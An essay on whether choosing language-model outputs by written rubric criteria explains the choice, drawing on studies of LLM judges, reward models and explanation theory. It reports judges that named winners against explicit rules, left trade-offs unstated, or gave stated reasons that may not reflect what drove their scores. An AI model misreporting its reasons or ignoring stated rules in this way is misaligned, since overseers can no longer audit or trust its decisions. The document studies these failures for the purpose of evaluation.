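# Does selecting language-model outputs by explicit criteria explain the choice?

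## How selection by written criteria works, and why it is called transparent

A large language model is a program that writes text with some randomness, so the same request can produce many different answers. In best-of-n selection, developers generate several answers, rate each one, and return the one with the best rating. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of language models as judges of research agents, reports that many evaluation and deployment pipelines work this way.

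In many such systems the ratings follow written criteria, such as accuracy or tone. The people who build them often call the result transparent or interpretable, an attractive claim to make to a customer or auditor who asks why one answer was chosen over another. Anyone can redo the arithmetic that turns the ratings into a choice, but the ratings themselves usually come from a neural network, whose learned numbers even its makers cannot interpret.

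### The procedure

The model that writes the answers is the generator, and its n answers to one request are the candidates. A scoring model then rates each candidate. If the scoring model is a language model following instructions in a prompt, it is called a judge. The judge rates each candidate on one or more criteria, which are written properties such as "states the refund policy correctly". The rubric is the full set of criteria, with scales and any weights. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as "a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs".

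A candidate's rating on one criterion is its criterion score. The selection rule is whatever procedure turns all the criterion scores into a choice. A common rule multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the products and takes the candidate with the highest total:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}} \; \sum_j w_j \, s_j(x, y)$$

Here x is the request, y is one of the n candidates, s_j(x, y) is the score of candidate y on criterion j, and w_j is the weight of that criterion. "Arg max" means the candidate with the largest sum.

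Anyone can read the weights and redo the sum and the comparison by hand, but the scores can be harder to check. A few lines of code can score a criterion like "under 150 words", but scoring accuracy or tone usually takes a neural network, and then s_j(x, y) stands for a very long computation over learned numbers. The builder intended a score labeled "tone" to measure tone, but it may not do so.

Suppose a customer asks a shop for a refund and the shop's system drafts three replies. A judge scores each reply from 1 to 5 on three criteria, with the weights in brackets.

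| Reply | Accuracy (0.5) | Completeness (0.3) | Tone (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3.9 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3.8 |

Reply B wins by a margin of 0.1, the difference between its total score and the runner-up's. B only equals A on accuracy, the criterion with the most weight, and is the least complete of the three. Compared with A, it scores 0.3 points lower on completeness and 0.4 higher on tone after weighting, so tone, the criterion with the least weight, decided the result. This account of the arithmetic is correct and follows from the table. But the table doesn't show why B got a 5 for tone and A only a 3. That matters because a 4 for B's tone would have cut its total to 3.7 and left A and C tied for first place.

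The formula also does not specify how to break ties. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four candidates, the best of which has a true quality of 0.90. If the judge gives all four the same top score, the pick is effectively random and the expected quality drops to about 0.74. A full description of the selection rule therefore has to include how ties are broken, whether by a random draw or by the order in which the candidates arrived.

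*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), from the company Scale AI, describes one such system, which chooses between attempted repairs to software. For each of 500 programming problems, the generator writes 16 candidate repairs. A separate model explores the code and writes a rubric of yes/no criteria, such as whether the change is small enough and whether it does what the problem description requires. Each criterion has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (must have). A judge, which sees the final repair but not the work that led to it, marks each criterion as met or unmet. A repair's score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight, and the system chooses the repair with the highest score.

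With one of the two generators Raghavendra and colleagues tried, a random pick among the 16 candidate repairs solved 22.6% of the problems, the rubric's pick solved 40.6%, and a perfect selector would have solved 51.4%. A judge that gave one overall score without a rubric reached 37.1%. The rubric helped, but this comparison does not isolate its effect, because the model that wrote the rubric had looked through the code and the rubric-free judge had not. The researchers call their signal "more robust and interpretable". The percentages are good evidence that the procedure picks better repairs, but they do not show that it is interpretable, which depends on what a person can learn from the scores.

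### Variants

Systems that all advertise written criteria can differ a good deal in how much of the decision a reader can follow.

These methods differ most in whether a formula or the judge combines the criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Rubrics as Rewards*. In one version, a judge checks each criterion separately and a formula combines the results with fixed weights of 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. In the other, the judge gets the whole rubric in its prompt and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating gave the best results overall, though Gunjal and colleagues grant that explicit weights offer "greater interpretability" and leave the choice to practitioners. The version that worked best is therefore harder to call transparent, because the judge doesn't show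 how it weighed the criteria. Applied to the refund replies, it might return an 8 for B without a score for each criterion.

*BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) describes a system for answering biomedical questions. A judge receives all the candidate answers together and scores each from 0 to 1 on correctness, faithfulness to the retrieved documents and completeness, with a short rationale. It then either picks a winner or writes a new answer from parts of several. The system's builders chose this method over a fixed rule for combining the candidates. Users would therefore get a score for each criterion but no stated formula leading from the scores to the answer.

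A judge can also compare candidates instead of rating each one. Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *R3*, train a single scoring model for three formats: a score from 1 to 5 for one answer, a choice between two answers, and a true/false verdict. Pairwise comparisons don't give each candidate a total score, so a system with more than two candidates needs another rule to turn the comparisons into one winner. Judging also seems to get harder with more candidates. In *Time to REFLECT*, judges were less accurate at picking a verified good run from a set that also held four to seven flawed ones than at telling it from one flawed run at a time. Some drop is expected, since each extra candidate is another chance to make a mistake, but a judge's accuracy on pairs is a poor guide to how well it will select from a larger set.

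Smaller settings matter too. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied three of them on medical and scientific questions, using eight combinations of generator, judge and subject.

- Ratings from 0 to 10 produced fewer ties than true/false verdicts in all eight combinations, but they were not consistently more accurate.
- Asking about all the criteria in one call, which is cheaper, lowered accuracy in seven of the eight. It also made the smaller judge more lenient, and more so for criteria early or midway in the list than for those near its end.
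- A judge that gave its verdict first and its written reason afterwards was the most accurate in five of the eight, compared with judges that gave the reason first or gave none.

These tests measured accuracy against the majority vote of three stronger language models, so the figures measure agreement with those models, not with people. The last result matters for transparency because the judge did better when it wrote its reason after its verdict, and a reason written then cannot have influenced the verdict.

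Experts may write the criteria. For HealthBench, a medical test cited by Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations. This is expensive, so developers increasingly have language models write the rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues had models write 7 to 20 criteria per question, based on a reference answer. When a model writes the rubric, anyone can still read the criteria, but it may be that no person decided they were the right ones, and a rubric can leave out things that matter.

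The scores can be used for selection or for training. In selection, they determine which of the finished candidates is chosen. Zhang and colleagues found that the average gain over a single answer, as graded by another language model, grew from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 with 40. In training, the scores serve as rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts the generator so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The same rubric can serve both purposes. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which deals with models that generate images as well as text, places the rubric in the judge's prompt and uses the judge's preferences as the training reward. Selection leaves a record of scores for the answer a person receives and for its rivals, whereas training leaves only a changed model, with no scores for that answer.

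### An early case: Rule-Based Rewards

OpenAI published a clear example of the whole construction in 2024. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests in the right manner without also refusing harmless ones. They broke the desired behaviour down into yes/no statements, which they called propositions, such as "Response contains a short apology" or a statement that the reply uses judgmental language. A language model acting as grader reads each reply and answers yes or no to each proposition. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes a number, φ_i. The reward for reply c to prompt p is then

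$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i \, \phi_i(p,c)$$

where R_rm is the score of an ordinary reward model, a neural network that has learned from human comparisons which replies people find helpful. The sum on the right has the same shape as the selection formula, with about 20 terms for each type of reply. (Besides the single propositions, it includes a few combined ones, such as the probability that the reply is "ideal".)

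In the main version, the researchers fitted the weights to example replies instead of choosing them by hand. They generated replies of known rank, for instance a perfect refusal, two clumsy ones and one that supplied the forbidden material, and fitted the weights so that better replies would get higher totals. Whenever a better reply failed to beat a worse one by at least one point, the shortfall counted as an error, and the fitting procedure looked for the weights with the smallest average error. Because there were so few weights, this took a couple of minutes on a laptop.

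In human evaluations, the resulting model scored 97.1 on a combined measure of avoiding unsafe replies and avoiding needless refusals. A model trained on human safety ratings scored 91.7, and one trained only to be helpful scored 95.8.

The propositions are in plain English and the weights are a short list of numbers, so a reader can follow part of the formula. But a weight does not simply measure how much OpenAI cared about a proposition. The weights were fitted to make the total correct with the reward model's score included, so a large weight may only offset a reward model that scored responses in the opposite direction. The reward model's score is also opaque, because the formula includes it only as a number.

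The grader is the larger problem. Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes on replies they had labelled by hand. The smallest judged 43.8% of the propositions correctly, which is worse than a coin toss, the next two 68.1% and 74.8%, and the largest 93.6%. All four used the same propositions, so a person reading those propositions could not tell which grader had produced the scores. Mu and colleagues claim "greater control, accuracy and ease of updating", and one can test all of these without knowing how the grader reaches its answers.

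### What later papers claim

Later papers use stronger words. Gunjal and colleagues present their rubrics as "a scalable and transparent alternative to opaque reward modeling". *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers "a transparent, auditable alternative to black-box neural reward models". Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) write in *CDRRM* that a rubric-based reward yields "a transparent and interpretable evaluation".

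They all contrast their method with the ordinary reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns one number. Such a model is a black box, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot read its inner workings. Anugraha and colleagues give the example of a score of 0.6543 on a scale from 0 to 1. The user can only guess whether it reflects helpfulness, correctness, coherence or some mixture.

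Compared with that baseline, the claims have some merit. With a rubric, people can see what the judge was told to look for. They can object to a criterion, and with a prompted judge they can change it without retraining anything. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asked for a short summary of a company. Without a rubric, the judge chose a long, heavily formatted answer that broke off mid-sentence, and praised it as comprehensive. With a rubric that required a complete summary and no unrequested headings or bullet points, the judge chose the short answer and named the rules that the long one had broken, so a person can check the verdict against the text.

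A neural network still makes the judgment when a rubric is used, as the papers' formulas show. In Xie and colleagues' version, a language model receives the request, two answers and the rubric, and returns a preference. Liu and colleagues write r_θ for the "black-box reward function" of the older approach, and use the same symbol for their own reward, which takes the list of criteria as an extra input. The criteria are explicit, but how the function uses them is as hard to see as the workings of the older one.

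It is also unclear how much the criteria affect the choice. Xie and colleagues tested judges on RewardBench 2, a set of answers where the better one is known. Their rubric raised the score of a small judge, Qwen3-8B, from 74.4% to 80.9%. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 86.7% without a rubric and 86.9% or 87.9% with one, depending on the data behind the rubric. The stronger judge evidently picked nearly as many right answers without a rubric as with one. Its verdicts with the rubric may follow the criteria closely, or they may be mostly the ones it would have given anyway.

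A test by Liu and colleagues leaves the same doubt. They took training data from an earlier rubric method, removed up to three criteria per example at random and retrained the scoring model. Accuracy had been 95.65% and changed by at most 0.42 percentage points. They conclude that many of the criteria were redundant, which seems likely. But the model might also be relying on something other than the rubric, and accuracy figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

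### Faithful and plausible

Many judges also write a stated reason, a text in which the model gives its grounds for a score or verdict. Some write a reasoning trace as well, the text a model produces while working towards its answer. A stated reason is faithful if it describes what actually produced the decision, and plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful.

Suppose the judge gives B a 5 for tone and explains that the reply "apologises warmly and thanks the customer". If B does both, the reason is plausible, but it is faithful only if the apology and thanks raised the score. If the judge instead favoured B because it was the shortest reply, the reason would describe the reply accurately but misstate why it scored well, and nobody could discover this by reading the reason more carefully.

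(The word has other uses nearby. The "faithfulness" that *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* lists among its criteria means that an answer sticks to its source documents. When Chen and colleagues warn that "faithful execution cannot be assumed", they mean that a judge may not apply the criteria as written.)

On most accounts, a convincing text that misreports the cause of a decision is a poor explanation of it. The usual ways of producing stated reasons do little to rule out such texts. For example, to train their model to explain its scores, Anugraha and colleagues collected reasoning traces from another model, DeepSeek-R1, and kept those that ended in the correct score. A third model shortened the traces that were too long. Human reviewers then checked the original traces for factual correctness and logical coherence. These checks are sensible, but a trace could pass them all without describing how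 DeepSeek-R1 reached its score, let alone how the model trained on that trace reaches its own.

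## What an explanation of the choice would have to answer

A person who asks why a system chose one output may want to know any of four things:

- Why does the system use these criteria and weights?
- Why did each candidate get its scores?
- Why did the winner beat the runner-up?
- Why did the generator write these candidates and no others?

Suppose the shop publishes its rubric. The customer knows the three weights, but not why the shop chose them. The weights matter, because if the shop moved 0.1 from tone to accuracy, reply A would win with 3.9 to B's 3.8. Only people at the shop can explain the choice of weights. Perhaps customers had complained about curt replies, or somebody just picked round numbers. The rubric answers part of the question about criteria and weights, and none of the other three questions.

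If the shop also publishes the scores, anyone can work out why B beat the others, but not why the judge gave B a 5 for tone.

Neither document explains why the generator produced these candidates. If all three drafts refuse the refund, the customer probably wants to know why the shop said no. The scores don't explain the refusal, because they only compare the drafts with one another. The refusal came from the generator or its instructions, before scoring. A draft that granted the refund might have scored highest, but the generator didn't produce one.

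### Why this reply and not that one

The question about the winner and the runner-up takes the usual form of everyday questions. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of social science research, argues that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than something else. Such questions are often easier to answer, because the explainer needs to know only what differs between the two cases, not every cause. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) gives the example of someone who asks why a bird is not a magpie. The bird's beak and feathers don't help answer the question, because magpies have them too, but its colouring and wingspan do.

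Criterion scores suit this kind of answer well. Here are the weighted differences between B and each of its rivals:

| Criterion | B minus A | B minus C |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Completeness | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Tone | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Total | +0.1 | +0.1 |

B beat A on tone alone. B was much less complete than C, and beat it only because it was ahead on both accuracy and tone. "B had the best tone" is therefore a good answer for a customer who asks why B was chosen over A, but a poor one for a customer who asks why it was chosen over C. If a system prints a separate rationale for each reply, the reader still has to compare them, since, as Miller points out, putting two complete explanations side by side does not identify the difference.

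Philosophers disagree about how special these questions are. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites Ruben, who thinks traditional theories of explanation can handle them. A shorter answer has a practical advantage whichever side is right.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) warns against confusing contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones, which show what small change to the input would have changed the outcome. The score table gives only half of a counterfactual. It shows the shop that B would not have won with one point less for tone, but not which words in B earned that point.

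### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

An answer to the question about scores has to be faithful, not just plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case.

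They conclude that nobody should measure faithfulness by asking people to rate explanations. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Evaluators shouldn't rely on correct answers either, because an explanation must also account for the model's mistakes. By this standard, the people who checked reasoning traces for Anugraha and colleagues were measuring plausibility.

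Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find some input on which it is wrong. They would rather ask how faithful it is, and for which models, tasks and kinds of input. This seems the right way to assess a judge's stated reasons, which might be reliable for completeness, where a required item is either there or missing, but unreliable for tone. In that case, the judge's builder could honestly claim only that the reasons are reliable for completeness.

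### Predicting the next decision

Simulatability measures how much an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do in a new case. Researchers compare the predictions of readers who have the explanation with those of readers who don't, since many decisions are easy to guess without one. In the refund example, a reader might learn that B got a 5 for tone because it apologises warmly, then predict B's score with the apology removed. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, in which the predictor must be a person or a language model, and uses it to measure how useful an explanation is.

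Language models' explanations of their own answers have had mixed results on this test. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which worked mainly with tabular data, explanations from the small model Qwen 3 1.7B raised predictors' accuracy from 66.2% to 71.5%, removing about a sixth of their errors. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, and found no gain from the explanations of two other Qwen models, one of them very large. After further training, the models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific, and often wrong claims about what would change the answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) had a language model rewrite explanations and found that fluency did not necessarily make them more useful for prediction. A judge with a rubric could do better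 or worse than these models, so its builder would have to run the same test on it.

### Models that people can read

The word "simulatability" also has a stricter meaning. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) uses it for a model so simple that a person can work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The shop's selection rule easily meets this standard, since it takes only nine multiplications, a few additions and a comparison. Lipton distinguishes simulatability from two other kinds of transparency. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, and it has algorithmic transparency if people understand how its training works, for instance well enough to prove that it will reach a unique solution. Post-hoc explanations offer information after the fact without necessarily revealing how the model works. A reason that a judge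 writes after giving its score is a post-hoc explanation.

The shop's system looks more decomposable than it is, because the inputs to the weighted sum have plain names but come from a neural network. Lipton advises anyone who calls a model interpretable to fix a specific definition first. An auditor can check whether a person can redo the selection rule by hand, but can't check whether the system is "interpretable" until that word is defined.

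*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people should build readable models instead of explaining unreadable ones. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. It may also predict the black box's outputs from factors the black box doesn't use. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and accused the tool of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

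A weighted sum of three scores resembles the short, additive models that Rudin recommends. But Rudin argues largely from data whose features already mean something, such as age and number of past crimes. Using only those two, a three-rule model predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS does. A refund reply is free text, and the shop gets its features from a neural network, so the readable model depends on a black box. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating any claim that a model is readable by design as unproven until someone tests it. They cite attention mechanisms, parts of a neural network that some researchers considered readable until later work cast doubt on this.

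### The case that criteria are enough

These requirements may be too strict. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold algorithms to a standard that people do not meet. A sentencing judge may list the relevant factors and their weights, but we cannot see how the judge arrived at those weights. Psychologists have found that people often misreport their own motives. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. Committee members have to justify themselves to one another, but groups can accept weak reasons. In one experiment, people were more willing to let a stranger jump a photocopier queue when the stranger gave a reason, even if it was only that they had to make copies.

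Society still accepts the reasons that courts and committees give, because a few sentences are usually enough for others to assess a decision. Zerilli and colleagues think the same kind of explanation should be enough for machines, and suggest disclosing the weight of each factor. By that standard, the shop's rubric and score table explain a choice about as well as a hiring panel's score sheet does. People may resist the comparison because they overestimate how well they understand human decisions, an idea from Bonezzi and colleagues that Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society.

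A person can also check a justification without knowing what caused the choice. A manager can read reply B, compare it with the refund policy and agree that it is the best of the three. The reply is equally good whether the judge responded to its apology or its length. In a later paper, *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli gives the example of a council that bans tall buildings. Scans of the members' brains would be less useful to residents than the two or three considerations that swayed the majority.

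However, Zerilli requires that the reasons let people predict the system's behaviour significantly better than chance, even if they don't mirror its inner computation, because that is how anyone verifies that the cited factors were at work. Zerilli's examples include an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The short explanation "snow" is enough to show that the classification was unjustified, but researchers found it by analysing the classifier from outside, not by asking it for a reason. So even under this defence of brief reasons, the shop would have to test its judge.

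### What a justification leaves out

A justification can show that a choice is defensible without identifying what caused it, and the same cause will affect the next choice. Suppose the judge actually rewards short replies, and the warm replies so far have all happened to be short. "Warm replies score well" would justify each choice and predict most of them. If the generator then began to write long, warm replies, their tone scores would drop, and only someone who knew that the judge rewarded short replies would have expected it.

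Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, make a similar point with the crash of Lion Air Flight 610. The control system of the Boeing 737 Max 8 relied heavily on one sensor for the aircraft's angle, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the system pushed the nose down. An explanation in terms of reasons is that the system "believed" the plane was climbing, but an engineer needs to know that a single faulty sensor could produce that belief. Zerilli accepts that malfunctions may call for this deeper kind of explanation. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can inspect and redesign an algorithm far more easily than a brain, which is a reason to demand more of it. They also doubt that short reasons are always available, since a neural network may rely on combinations of inputs that have no everyday name. A tone score could depend on such a combination.

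Peters (2022) argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that people tend to hold themselves to the reasons they give. A manager who rejects one applicant for lack of experience will face criticism for hiring an equally inexperienced one the next week. The stated reason can therefore help others predict the manager's later decisions, even if it did not cause the first one. An explanation added to a black box does not constrain its later decisions in this way. A judge that writes its reason before its score is a partial exception, because the reason can influence that score. But the reason won't affect replies to the next customer unless the builder feeds it back in.

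Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that people may be just as opaque as machines, but argues that human opacity is stable and similar from person to person, so others know roughly what to expect, while AI systems vary widely and change fast. Rubric-based judges vary in this way. OpenAI's four graders, for example, applied the same propositions with very different accuracy. Replacing the judge changes what produces the scores, even if the rubric stays the same.

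The comparison with human panels is a good argument for allowing opaque judges, but a much weaker argument that their choices are explained, since a panel's score sheet doesn't explain much either.

### Which uses need the cause

An appeal often needs only a justification. A customer who says that reply B misstates the refund policy needs the rubric, the accuracy score and someone with the power to correct the reply. Lipton suggests that an explanation meant for contesting a decision should make claims that people can prove false and offer a way to change the decision if they do. But a customer who suspects that the judge marked a reply down for an improper reason wants to know what caused the lower score, and the rubric cannot show that.

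Debugging a choice nearly always requires knowing its cause. If the judge gave B a 5 for tone because B was short, rewriting the tone criterion to ask for more warmth may fix nothing. Predicting choices requires only a reliable pattern as long as new cases resemble the old ones, but the cause becomes important when the generator, the judge or the kind of request changes.

Bias is the hardest to detect from published criteria, because a respectable criterion can hide it. Lipton notes that acceptance decisions credited to virtues such as "leadership" or "originality" have often disguised racial or gender discrimination. A tone score could likewise hide a preference for one dialect. Each choice might look defensible on its own, particularly when the candidates are close. The shop would find the preference only by changing nothing but the dialect in many replies and comparing the scores.

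## First test: does the stated rule produce the choice?

The selection rule is the easiest part of a transparency claim to check. An auditor calculates the winner from the logged scores and weights and compares it with the output the system sent. If the two differ, the published rule either isn't the one the system used or is only part of it.

### Recomputing the winner

When ordinary code adds up the scores, this check almost always passes because the code applies the stated rule. For the refund replies, the totals match the shop's choice of reply B. A mismatch would point to a software fault or a bad log, such as one that lists the current weights when the system used last month's.

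The auditor needs the scores from the original run, because a judge may give different ones when asked again. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that when judges rated each response ten times, their ratings varied. In the shared task for automatic judges described in *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026), one team found that reordering the criteria in the prompt's rubric changed the scores far more than repeating the run did. A useful log therefore also includes the exact prompt.

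It should also mark any score the judge never gave. Judges sometimes return text that a program can't read as a score. The program may then fill in a default, and the sum will still come out right.

In some systems, an auditor can recompute little of the choice. In one best-of-n experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the judge the full rubric and asked for a single score from 0 to 100, with no separate scores for the criteria. Ties for the top score went to the response generated first. An auditor could confirm only that the highest-scoring response was chosen and that the tie-break worked as described.

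### When the judge gives its own verdict

Many judges rate each criterion and then give a separate overall verdict. No formula connects the two, so the verdict may not match the ratings, and comparing them is a real test of whether the stated rule produces the choice.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, ran such a test on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. A judge sees two answers to each question, one from the model under test and one from a fixed baseline model. It compares them on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, each on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and then gives an overall verdict on the same scale. Feuer and colleagues converted all six verdicts to numbers from 1 to 5 and used regression to find the weights that best predict the overall verdict from the five criterion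 scores.

They measured the fit with R-squared. This is one minus the ratio of two sums: the squared gaps between the actual and predicted verdicts, and the squared gaps that result from always guessing the average verdict. An R-squared of 1 means that the criterion scores predict every verdict exactly, and 0 means that they do no better than guessing the average. Feuer and colleagues also tried a more flexible regression with squares and products of the scores, which helped very little. The table shows what the better of the two fits left unexplained.

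| Judge | Unexplained variance in the overall verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

For the last judge, the five criterion scores are almost unrelated to the overall verdict, so a developer who showed users those scores as the explanation would be explaining very little of the result.

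Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't follow their rubrics, but their prompt told the judge to rate the criteria and then think about how to weight them "for this particular task and knowledge domain". A judge that followed this instruction would use different weights for a coding question and a poem, while the regression fits one set of weights to all 500 questions. Suppose a judge decides half the questions purely on correctness and the other half purely on style, and the two scores are unrelated. The best single set of weights would then weight them equally and leave 50% of the variance unexplained, although the judge followed a simple rule every time. Feuer and colleagues define a regression with separate weights for each cluster of questions, which would allow for this variation, but they report no results from it.

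Another of their findings weakens this defence. Scores on different criteria were nearly interchangeable, with rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs, averaged over the four judges. (This may be a halo effect, where a judge's overall impression influences every rating.) When two scores are that closely correlated, how a judge weights them hardly matters. In the example above, a correlation of 0.93 between correctness and style cuts the unexplained variance from 50% to 3.5%. If the correlations are as high for each judge's individual verdicts, shifting weights can't account for figures like 70% or 90%. But an average over four judges doesn't establish that they are that high for DeepSeek-R1-32B.

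Unreadable output also adds some noise. When DeepSeek-R1-32B answered without reasoning, the researchers could not extract its scores in about 13% to 17% of cases and recorded "no preference" instead. These cases seem too few to explain most of the gap.

R-squared is also stricter than selection requires. It counts an error when the criterion scores predict "better" and the judge's verdict is "much better", though the same answer wins either way. For a best-of-n system, a more useful measure would be how often the criterion scores and the verdict favour the same candidate.

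Averages can hide how poorly criteria explain individual verdicts. Arena-Hard Auto combines its verdicts into a rating for each model, and the criteria explain 99.8% of the variance in those ratings. Much of the noise in single verdicts cancels out over hundreds of questions. A company could therefore truthfully report that its criteria fit its model rankings almost perfectly, even if those criteria were a poor guide to why a particular customer got a particular reply.

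Feuer and colleagues' study has also drawn criticism for reporting Cronbach's alpha, a measure from educational testing of how consistently a set of test items ranks the people who take it. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examined the version for yes/no scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked constructed science answers against lists of ten points, and its verdicts gave a coefficient of 0.5223. The correct verdicts gave 0.5231, so a perfect judge would have looked no more reliable. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, Zhu could move the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the answers varied in quality.

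Zhu grants that Feuer and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing four judges on the same benchmark. Zhu adds that alpha still may not rank the judges by accuracy, because errors that cluster together can raise it. Zhu's criticism is not about the R-squared results. But R-squared is also a ratio that depends on how much the material varies, so the same judge would get a lower R-squared on a set of nearly equal answers, where the verdicts vary little.

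### When the rubric gives no weights

A rubric that lists criteria without weights often doesn't determine a winner. Reply B beats A by two points on tone and loses by one on completeness, so B wins only if tone has more than half the weight of completeness. B wins with the shop's weights of 0.2 for tone and 0.3 for completeness, but A would win if they were 0.1 and 0.4. Without the weights, the shop's rubric would be consistent with either choice.

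Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tested what judges do in such cases. To test rule-following separately from reading the answers, they told each judge which of two answers was better on each of five criteria. The prompt also gave the rule that an answer wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on at least one criterion, the judge had to reply that the result was undetermined. They told it not to invent weights or go by the majority of criteria.

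With reasoning switched off, six open-weight models correctly handled all 2,855 pairs that had no conflict. On the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, they named a winner anyway in 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B) of cases. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, 577 of these choices across the six models stayed the same. All 577 went to the answer that was ahead on more criteria, a rule the prompt had forbidden, so an auditor who read only the prompt would have had the wrong rule.

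Models that reason before answering did far better. In a similar test with reasoning switched on, three open-weight models broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments. GPT-6.1-sol, a stronger model that had to read the answers itself, made no such error in 400 judgments. Feuer and colleagues studied older judges, so their figures are probably a poor guide to how well a current reasoning model follows a written rule.

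But someone has to write the rule down. When Pan and colleagues left the trade-offs open, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 176 of the same 400 cases, and in 119 of those its output didn't state the trade-off it had made. The output format changed along with the instruction, so the instruction may not explain all of the difference. The model broke no rule in those cases because it had been given none. The reader gets correct criterion scores and a verdict, but no explanation of how the scores led to the verdict.

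Even when a model applies a stated rule correctly, its verdict can differ from the one human ratings imply. Pan and colleagues also used 23 pairs of answers on which four human raters agreed that each answer was better in some respect. Under the explicit rule it was given, GPT-6.1-sol should have called every pair undetermined, but it named a winner in 16 of 45 judgments. Each time, the verdict followed correctly from the model's own criterion scores, which differed from the human ones, so an auditor who recomputed the winner from the log would have found no error.

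### Margins and ties

Even when the stated rule does produce the choice, the result may depend on a small difference in scores. If B had scored one point lower on tone, the shop's tie-break would have decided between A and C.

Taking one point from B on any criterion, not just tone, changes the winner, and so does adding one to either rival, because each point is worth at least twice B's margin. This holds whenever the margin is smaller than the smallest weight and the judge scores in whole points. Judges' ratings vary between runs, so a shop that ran its judge again might well send a different reply.

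Exact ties are common too. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) used three judges to score 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts, about four per prompt. How often the top score was tied depended mostly on the scoring format and very little on the judge.

| Format | Prompts with a tie for first place |
|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 77–78% |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 60–66% |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 40–47% |
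| Comparing every pair of answers | 4–10% |

The judges' scores were much coarser than a scale of 0 to 100 allows. They used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible values, and most of their scores were multiples of five. Gondara and colleagues estimate that the scale is effectively equivalent to 7 to 12 equally used levels, two to three times as many as a scale of 1 to 5 provides.

These are overall scores. Scoring many criteria separately and adding them up should produce fewer ties, because there are many more possible totals. In *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task*, one team scored about twenty criteria per question, combined them using the rubric's weights and got no ties. Avoiding ties is an advantage of explicit criteria, but it doesn't make the differences meaningful, since a lead of 0.01 may be only noise in one of the twenty scores.

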